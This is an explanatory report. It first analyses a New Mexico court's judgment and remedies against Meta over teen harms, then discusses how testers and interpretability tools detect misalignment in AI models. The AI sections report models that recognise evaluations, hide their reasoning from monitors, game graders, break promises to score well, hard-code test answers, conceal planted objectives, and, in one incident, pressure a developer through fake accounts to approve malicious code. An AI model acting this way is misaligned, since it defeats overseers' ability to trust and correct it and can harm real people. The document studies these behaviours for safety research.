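Meta compared its platforms to a polluting factory to argue that a court may stop the pollution but may not close the factory. Judge Biedscheid agreed and used the analogy himself. In his version, the platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its product, and the pollution is psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation. He treated the nuisance as public because the harm spreads to schools, hospitals and the police.

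Biedscheid also did not have to find that Meta was the only cause. American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram, but school staff testified that Instagram gave them the most trouble. He followed a California case in which makers of lead paint could not escape liability by blaming one another. He accepted Meta's argument that many other things damage teenagers' mental health, but held that a defendant must take its victims as it finds them. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares this to the rule that protects a plaintiff with an unusually thin skull.

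In the judgment, Biedscheid also inferred harm from the features themselves. Even without Ward's percentages, he wrote, the "highly probable result" of features that quantify popularity and encourage use at all hours would be more anxiety, depression and sleep deprivation among teenagers.

The inference is strongest for sleep. Notifications at night can wake people, and Meta's staff had reported in 2022 that 7.4% of Instagram's weekly teenage users were on it at times that probably reduced their sleep. The inference is weaker for depression, because a judge would need research on how like counts affect people to know that they make teenagers depressed, and Meta's experts were disputing research of that kind. So this argument could still hold without Ward's estimate, but it needs some evidence about effects.

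### What Meta has to do

Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state's expert had proposed a fifteen-year programme. Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer programme would treat harms that do not exist yet, and he reduced the sum further because other companies share the blame. With the jury's penalties, Meta must pay $942 million in total.

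He also set rules for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- Meta must limit them to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together, an average of three hours a day.
- It may not send them push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. or during school hours, apart from messages from people they are connected to and urgent alerts.
- It must hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them.
- It may not recommend their accounts to adults they are not connected to.
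- It must show them a link to safety information at least once a week.

These obligations also last five years, but the period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

The order does not change autoplay or infinite scroll, and it grants "no abatement relief" on the design of Meta's algorithms. That phrase is slightly misleading, because the order bars Meta's software from recommending a child's account to an adult stranger. The judge restricted what the algorithm may produce and left Meta to decide how to comply.

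### Why the judge left autoplay alone

Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and notifications make the platforms "very difficult to stop" using for many people. The US Surgeon General had recommended in 2026 that companies eliminate such features, but the New Mexico First Judicial District Court gives four reasons for not ordering companies to do so.

The First Amendment stood in the way, as did Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Biedscheid thought autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations are closely tied to content because they determine how people encounter other users' posts. Notifications and like counts are less closely tied to it, because a notification often arrives when the user is not in the app, and Meta can hide a like count without altering the post.

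Competition was another reason. Meta's rivals use the same features and were not in court, so an order against Meta alone might have damaged its business without protecting teenagers who moved to another app. The 90-hour limit has the same problem, since a teenager who reaches it can switch to TikTok. Biedscheid says he largely adopted Meta's own proposals on problematic use, which may be why he was not concerned about the limit.

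The judge also called the state's requests about algorithms "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Narayanan had shown that Meta could pursue other goals, but a court that ordered Meta to rank posts for wellbeing would need a way to tell whether it had obeyed. The judge also held that legislatures and government agencies should set the rules for features used across an industry. News From The States reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but complained about the decades-old laws that limit what his office can do.

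Biedscheid relied on warnings and education for the features he left alone. This is a weak remedy, given his own findings. If the problem with infinite scroll is that teenagers have immature judgment and find it hard to resist, telling them so will not help them much, though it may help their parents.

### Whether a feature can be separated from what it shows

Meta had argued that Section 230 barred the whole nuisance claim. Biedscheid rejected this argument because the state was objecting to the platforms' design, not to users' posts. But in deciding the remedy, he treated three of the same design features as too closely tied to those posts to change.

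Critics of such lawsuits say that a platform's design features cannot be separated from its posts. They argue that infinite scroll would not hold anyone's attention if the posts were dull. A teenager keeps watching because she likes the videos, so on this view a penalty for infinite scroll is a penalty for showing her those videos.

Courts have answered this in different ways, and Biedscheid cited three examples. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The plaintiffs said that the filter, together with the app's reward system, encouraged dangerous driving. Snap had made the filter itself, so its design was easier to separate from users' posts than most features of a video feed are.

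Nevada's Supreme Court gave a broader answer in a 2025 case against TikTok. It held that a claim about features meant to keep young users on the app concerned the company's duty to provide a reasonably safe product, not a failure to edit or remove posts. This distinction fits autoplay well, because TikTok could turn it off without deleting any videos.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a "Blackout Challenge", so the content mattered in this case. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, and that Section 230 did not protect TikTok because it covers only other people's content. But if ranking is a company's own expression, the First Amendment may protect it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as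 expression, but it did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave.

The critics are right that infinite scroll needs attractive content to do harm, but that doesn't mean the harm depends on *which* content a platform shows. A loud concert can damage people's hearing whatever the band plays, and in 1989 the Supreme Court upheld New York City's rules for controlling the volume at concerts in Central Park, partly because the rules applied equally to all music. Similarly, a rule requiring a tap before each new video would apply equally to sermons and dance routines. Ranking is harder to separate from content, because changing a feed's goal changes which posts people see. Autoplay therefore seems closer to notifications than to ranking, although Biedscheid grouped it with ranking.

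A payment does not require Meta to present anyone's speech in a particular way, as an order to redesign the feed would. One could defend Biedscheid's different treatment of liability and remedy on this ground, but having to pay $567 million for the effects of its design still gives Meta an obvious reason to change it.

### A single plaintiff in Los Angeles

A Los Angeles jury reached a verdict the day after the New Mexico jury finished. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%.

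A negligence claim in California requires jurors to find that a company failed to take reasonable care, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing it, so a poor design alone is not enough. A substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause. Punitive damages also require malice, oppression or fraud.

Population estimates do little to settle an individual plaintiff's case. Ward calculated that 26% of young New Mexicans with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. If so, a young person picked at random from that group would probably have had the symptoms anyway. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence about herself, such as when her symptoms began and what else was happening in her life. Social media could also have harmed her even if its average effect were close to zero.

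YouTube said it would appeal. Its spokesman told the ABA Journal that YouTube is a streaming platform and "not a social media site". Snap and TikTok, which the woman had also sued, settled before the trial.

### Appeals, a settlement and the European case

Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. On 10 August the federal appeals court for the western states rejected an attempt by Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance to stop them under Section 230, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the platforms harmed them.

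A federal trial of the states' claims began in Oakland the same month. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try claims under their consumer protection laws (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). The trial also covered all 29 states' allegation that Meta illegally collected children's data. It ended early, on 26 August, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denied liability, so these claims produced no findings about design or harm. The suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to the privacy group EPIC.

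PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes the terms. By default, teenagers get two hours a day across Meta's apps, not counting messages or videos of at least 22 minutes, and Meta locks them out from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta must also offer them a chronological feed of accounts they follow and let parents keep autoplay off. A critic quoted by Techopedia complained that the terms left infinite scroll, autoplay and the algorithms in place. That is true for any teenager who keeps the usual feed, but the chronological option goes further than anything Biedscheid ordered. Meta could agree to it without a judge deciding whether the First Amendment allowed a court to impose it.

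The settlement also addresses competition. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits, Meta's allowance falls to one hour per app, while the total stays at two hours, and the overnight lockout starts at 10 p.m. Meta would owe the states about $5 billion more if its most profitable rivals had to make comparable payments.

The European Commission is acting under the Digital Services Act, which covers all very large platforms, so two of Biedscheid's reasons for restraint, competition and the role of legislatures, are much weaker there. The First Amendment and Section 230 do not apply. The Commission's findings on Meta's addictive design, which PPC Land dates to 10 July, are preliminary. Breaching the Act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion, based on the 2025 revenue of $201 billion reported in PBS's *Meta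 reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

### If the evidence of harm failed

The evidence could fail if Ward's estimate turns out to be wrong, or if researchers show that social media does not damage teenagers' mental health at all.

| Finding or order | If only Ward's estimate failed | If there were no harm to mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Meta built features to maximize engagement | Stands | Stands |
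| Deception, $375 million | Stands | Stands in part |
| Public nuisance | Probably stands | Stands only for sexual exploitation and disruption in schools |
| Fund of $567 million | The amount is open to challenge | Mostly falls |
| Los Angeles verdict | Stands | Falls |
| Appeals ruling on Section 230 | Stands | Stands |

The deception verdict does not depend on Ward's estimate, because the jury reached it in March and he presented the estimate in May. The verdict would be harder to defend if social media posed no risk to mental health, since Meta cannot have hidden a risk that did not exist. But the jury had also heard evidence about sexual exploitation, a separate danger. Part of the nuisance finding would survive for the same reason.

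The European case might also survive in part. If Meta never properly investigated whether infinite scroll was harming children, it could have broken its duty to assess risks even if the feature turned out not to be harming them. The Commission would then have little reason to make Meta remove it.

None of these courts held that a feature built to maximize engagement is unlawful in itself. If the feed harmed nobody, the finding that Meta built it to hold people's attention would have no legal consequence unless Meta had misled people about it. Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports on a judge's October order in a separate deception case, about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. The $25 billion is more than 25 times the combined amount Meta has to pay for the deception and the nuisance in the Santa Fe case.

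## Why the same behaviour can come from different AI systems

In the New Mexico case, the judge could learn what Meta's engineers wanted the feed to do by reading their slides. An AI developer's documents are a poorer guide to what its model aims at, because developers train a language model by adjusting its weights until it scores well, rather than writing its rules line by line. The trained model may pursue aims that nobody intended, which researchers call *misalignment*. To check for this, researchers can collect *behavioural evidence*, meaning what the model outputs or does on given inputs, and *internal evidence*, which comes from its weights and the activity inside it as it works.

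Behavioural evidence is easier to collect. The argument for looking inside as well has four steps:

1. Tests cover a finite set of inputs.
2. Systems with different aims can behave alike on that set.
3. Those systems may behave differently in use.
4. So good behaviour in tests does not establish good aims.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps. The third step gives someone who cares only about outcomes a reason to worry about that conclusion, since a bad aim is a sign of what the model will do once the tests are over. Tests are still good evidence under this argument, which does not show that looking inside the model would work any better.

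### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of different systems behaving alike in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person. Block imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines. It could discuss anything for an hour by looking up its replies. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

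Nobody could build Block's machine. If each line allowed only 20 sensible replies, a 100-line conversation could go in about 10¹³⁰ ways, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because he was attacking the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible answers.

Cognitive scientists call two systems "weakly equivalent" if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Richardson and colleagues point out that the Turing test checks only for weak equivalence. They discuss Centaur, a language model that its developers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts what people will do in new experiments better than models designed for those experiments. But it often still predicts people's choices when researchers remove the instructions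 or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not rely on the instructions' meaning.

Block's machine only partly supports the argument about AI safety. It answers sensibly throughout any possible hour-long conversation, so someone who wanted only that would have no reason to mind how it worked. A much smaller lookup table, listing only the questions in a safety test and an ideal answer to each, is more worrying because it would get a perfect score but be useless to anyone who asked a new question.

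### Two ways to fix a bug

Cherep and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which two AI agents have to fix a faulty program so that it passes its tests. Both agents get full marks, although one adds special cases for the failing tests and the other works out what kind of mistake the programmer made and corrects it.

For instance, a program might treat every year divisible by four as a leap year. Its tests check 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and it fails on 1900. One AI agent fixes this by adding a line that says 1900 is not a leap year. Another adds the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Both versions now pass all four tests, but only the second gives the right answer for 2100.

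Cherep and colleagues state the general problem as follows. Let *M*(π) be the score of an agent π, and φ(π) the property that testers care about, such as robustness. If there are two agents A and B for which

*M*(π_A) = *M*(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

then the score does not *identify* the property. A thousand more tests on ordinary years would not help, because the two programs agree on all of them. In this example anyone can see the difference by reading the repaired code, without looking inside the agent that wrote it. An agent that only approves or refuses loans leaves nothing comparable to read.

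### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Even if a model has no hidden aims, passing many tests shows only that its failure rate is probably low. If it fails each test with probability *p*, its chance of passing all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. Testers who see no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%.

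If people use the model a billion times, this bound allows 300,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but testers cannot establish that from these tests. They would need about three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses. How much this matters depends on the type of failure. Few companies would withdraw a chatbot over 300,000 clumsy replies, but even one successful attack on a power grid could be unacceptable.

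The tests also have to be independent. If 10,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the bound is about 3%.

Above all, the bound holds only if real use resembles the tests. Suppose the testers never thought of 1% of real uses, and the model fails in a tenth of these. It will fail a million times in a billion uses, and no number of passed tests on the other 99% will reveal this. Such failures have happened without any bad aims. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, describes early medical models that did well on one hospital's data, which led people to conclude wrongly that they would do well at another. Recent language models add a further difficulty because they may be able to tell a test from real use.

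### Models that notice tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for misalignment before their release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its methods. The model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the testers check whether it sabotages safety research. They also examine whether it can tell such scenarios from real use.

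AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November, considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), mentions related findings about other companies' models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

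The 96% is the share of runs in which Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of a test. It does not show how often the model decided that it was in one, or whether it then behaved differently. A comparison with ordinary use would help, because if the model raised the possibility just as often in real conversations, the thought could not help it tell the two apart. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for another model, Beam, which mentioned tests about as often in most safety evaluations as in real use. The exception was a test in which users try to talk the model out of its safety rules. The report adds that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

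Anthropic has tried to measure whether suspecting a test affects what its models do. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator examines each transcript of a behavioural audit with interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal computations. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models.

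According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that a model's awareness of evaluations affects the company's confidence in the model's safety. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction. The company had already warned about its earlier models in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

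A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better to make a good impression, or worse because it thinks no real person can get hurt. An incident in July 2026 illustrates the second possibility. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve malicious code.

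Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that so easily mistakes real people for simulated ones could do the same in real use.

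Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret because it can have different causes. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they noticed the test. Either would produce the same good results. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, faced a similar problem with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that these versions were so aware of tests that Apollo did not expect to learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments.

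Tests remain useful unless a model can recognise nearly all of them. A model might behave well whenever it suspects a test and fail half the time when it does not. If it suspects 96% of tests, it will fail 2% of them, and its chance of passing 100 independent tests is only about 13%. If it suspects every test, it will always pass, so its results provide no evidence to distinguish it from a trustworthy model.

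### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

A model can behave well only when someone is checking, even if it has no secret plan. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a *grader* (usually an automated process) scores its attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what users and developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what people want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

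Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell them apart by changing what a model believes about the grader. Their method has four steps:

1. They generate about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe a grader that rewards one harmless coding style, for example single quotation marks. They generate a similar number in which users prefer double quotation marks.
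2. They train one copy of the model on these documents until it treats them as true, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks.
4. They compare how often the two copies use single quotation marks.

The result is a gap:

gap = rate when the grader wants single quotes and users want double − rate when the grader wants double quotes and users want single

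A positive gap means the model favours the grader, and a negative gap means it favours users. A gap near zero could mean that it favours neither, or that it did not recall the documents during the task.

Each part of this design rules out another explanation for the model's behaviour. If the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the model might recognize a test and act accordingly. If they described only the grader's preference, a model that cared about users might infer that users wanted the same thing. The documents also never describe an AI system following anyone's preference, so the model cannot simply imitate what it has read.

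To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for all three on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users scored as slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to how that version was trained rather than to the method. They may be right, since the original model already leaned towards the grader, but the result suggests the method could miss a weak tendency to serve users.

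It did better on a model from the safety group Redwood Research that had learned to cheat on programming tests. For one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before the model learned to cheat.

Across four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the gap in favour of the grader on coding style grew, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In a test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

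| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The full results show that training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn a high score. Among copies that believed the grader rewards honesty, the rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9%, so a tester who saw only those results would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

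This is good evidence that two aims can produce the same behaviour in a real system, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on thousands of false documents might also change a model in unintended ways, and the method could stop working if future models detect that their beliefs were planted. In a simpler experiment that stated the preferences openly, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and chose the users' style.

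### The case for testing alone

The results on o3 also support the view that behavioural evidence is enough. Højmark and colleagues distinguished two aims by watching what copies of a model did, without reading its internal computations.

Shen offers a general argument for relying on behaviour, using a "ladder of model access". At level 0, people do not know that a model exists. At level 1, they know of it but can run it only in limited ways. At level 2, they can run it on any input, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. Shen argues that level 2 is enough to judge whether to trust a model. Trusting a model means expecting it to fulfil a "contract", which specifies the tasks, the kind of data and the standard of success, all of which concern what the model does. A program always gives the same output for the same input and random numbers, so anyone who can run it can measure whatever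 the contract requires. Doctors, for example, already trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

Shen also does not think that looking inside would be enough on its own. Programmers run complicated software to find its faults even when they can read every line, and the only way to find out what some programs do is to run them. A new drug likewise needs trials, however convincing the theory of how it works.

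One can accept that systems with different aims can behave alike in tests, yet dispute that they may then behave differently in use. The argument is that a model can respond only to its input, so it will treat an exact copy of a real user's request in a test just as it would treat the original. On this view, if a model notices that it is being tested, the test is unrealistic and should be improved. AISI has built a tool for this purpose that simulates realistic conditions of use.

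The reply succeeds where testers can sample real use. For example, a company can test how well its translation software handles customers' letters by running it on last month's letters. The reply works less well for agents that act over many steps. Once an agent does something that the recorded user or company did not respond to, the testers have to invent what would have happened next, and the agent may be able to tell from the invented part that it is being tested. Testers also have no records of situations that have never occurred, such as the first time an AI system has enough control over its developer's computers to prevent its own replacement.

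Testers can run a model on any input they choose, but they cannot run it on every input. Someone might train a model to misbehave only when a request contains a certain password of twenty random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such passwords, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 600 trillion years. Shen partly concedes the point, saying that testers who cannot obtain data like those in the contract have to infer how the model will behave from other evidence. Shen prefers direct measurement and advises pessimism about what models can do. So level 2 is enough for a contract that testers can sample, but not for a promise that a model will never do something disastrous in circumstances nobody has seen.

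Cherep and colleagues dispute the claim that systems with different aims will behave alike on the tests. They think testers should record more than a score and deliberately change the test conditions. For example, researchers compared learned controllers for walking robots with a simple oscillator that did not use the robot's sensors. Both did well on the usual measures, but when the sensors became unreliable, the learned controllers got much worse while the oscillator kept working. To find out whether a shopping agent follows a customer's preferences or just recommends the highest-rated product, testers can change the ratings and see whether its recommendations change too. Researchers exposed Centaur in the same way, by changing the instructions.

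Such tests can separate two explanations if somebody can find a situation where they predict different behaviour. They cannot eliminate every rival, because for any finite set of tests, some possible systems would pass them all and behave differently elsewhere. A defender of testing can answer that the remaining rivals become less plausible as the tests accumulate. A table of answers grows with every new question, but a model has a limited number of weights, so a model that passes thousands of varied tests has probably learned a general rule. This is a good answer to the examples of Block's machine and the agent that hard-codes its bug fixes.

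A model that follows the short, general rule of behaving well whenever someone might be checking will pass every test it recognizes, however varied the tests are. To detect such a model by its behaviour alone, testers need situations that it mistakes for real use, or some way to change its beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access to models, including to their internals. Without that access, governments and independent testers may soon find it difficult to verify companies' claims that their models will remain under control.

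## What evidence from inside an AI model is worth

Access to a model's internals helps evaluators only if they can work out what those internals mean. While a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these numbers exactly, but it is much harder to infer from them whether the model is, for example, trying to deceive its users. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the methods for making such inferences and notes that they differ in the evidence they provide and in how strong a claim they support.

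### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) explains how a probe for truth works. Researchers give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activations in one layer, and label each sentence true or false. The probe learns to predict the label from the activations alone. If it labels new sentences correctly, that layer contains information that separates the true sentences from the false ones.

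A probe's high score doesn't show that the information it detects is about truth. True statements are usually the ones that experts believe, so a probe that detected expert opinion would score about as well. Friedman and Duede describe an early truth probe, trained on affirmative statements, that failed when other researchers tried it on negated ones. Later probes did better on negated statements. Even a perfect probe would not show that the model *uses* the information when it generates text.

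Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe to find it, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. This second network turns each list of activations into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original from it. Researchers call the entries in the longer list *features* and give a feature a name, such as "AI regulation", based on the texts that make it large.

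A feature's name is only a hypothesis, and the features themselves depend on the texts that researchers use to train the autoencoder. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers had found using chat conversations. It did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

In an *intervention*, researchers change an activation and watch the effect. If strengthening the refusal feature makes a model refuse harmless requests, and weakening it makes the model answer harmful ones, then the feature's activity can cause refusals. A probe or an autoencoder alone can't support a causal claim like this. But interventions are often unreliable. Lee and colleagues point out that the same change may work on some inputs and not others, or alter several behaviours at once.

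An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because switching off the part of the model that was doing a job changes nothing if another part would have done the same job.

All these methods can find patterns that mean nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested so many places that some seemed to respond by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers can guard against this by running the same method on an untrained network. If it gives an equally good explanation there, they should distrust the original finding.

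### Models with a planted secret

A fairer test of these methods is to plant a problem in a model and see whether investigators can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave such a model to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. The model had learned from invented documents that the automated graders used in training give higher scores for odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. It then tried to score well by including these features, whether or not users wanted them. The researchers had also trained it to conceal this objective.

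*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective within the three days allowed. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but all three could also search the training data for suspicious documents. The comparison therefore does not show how much they gained from reading activations, though people often cite it as a success for interpretability.

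Sheshadri and colleagues tested each set of tools separately by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which could repeat the search nearly 900 times per set. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

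The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, all behavioural, raised this to between 52% and 58% by having a second AI model write many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of documents for the target to complete. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only mild training against admitting it. On models with stricter training against admissions, the same tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

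A tool can mislead the agent that uses it. One of the internal tools pushed a model's activations towards "honesty", and the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have. The success rate with this tool was only 22.3%. In other cases a tool produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. When one model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a better investigator might have used the same evidence better.

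The behavioural tools' lead may also come partly from how the researchers planted the secrets. Completing documents worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, presumably because the models reproduced what they had read. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from example conversations and been strictly trained not to admit their behaviour. On those models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model mentioned its planted bias and how often a purely behavioural audit succeeded. A model that acquired an aim by accident in training would have no invented documents to reproduce, and it might never mention the aim. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

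Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled directly for how much a model's own explanations reveal. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used up to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

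| The model's explanations | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best gradient method | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None taught | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 74.9 |
| Truthful | 73.0 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 72.0 |
| False | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

Gradient methods, which calculate how much a small change to each part of the input would shift the model's answer, were the only kind of internal tool that reliably helped. When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well. The gradient method's advantage was also partly due to how the agent reasoned. On the models that gave false explanations, a simple program that assumed the right form of rule and used only the ten decisions scored 78.5%, almost as high as the agent with the best internal tool. Each score is uncertain by about two points.

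Zhong and colleagues also found that the other internal tools failed because they responded mostly to which facts appeared in the input, and hardly at all to whether the model relied on them. For example, a car's colour leaves a trace in the activations even if the model ignores colour when it decides. Scores from the gradient methods separated the facts in the rule from the others fairly well, while scores from the autoencoders did no better than chance. A "deception" feature may therefore be active because the model is deceiving someone, or only because it is processing a text about deception.

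### How far single neurons can be read

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a network's individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example of a neuron in an image model that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons to save space.

Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence for this view, now thinks he and others misread it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

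Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. He also argues that many jobs that seem unrelated have a common origin. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls his essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and says the percentage depends on what one counts as a single job and how weak an activation one includes.

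In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to that fact.

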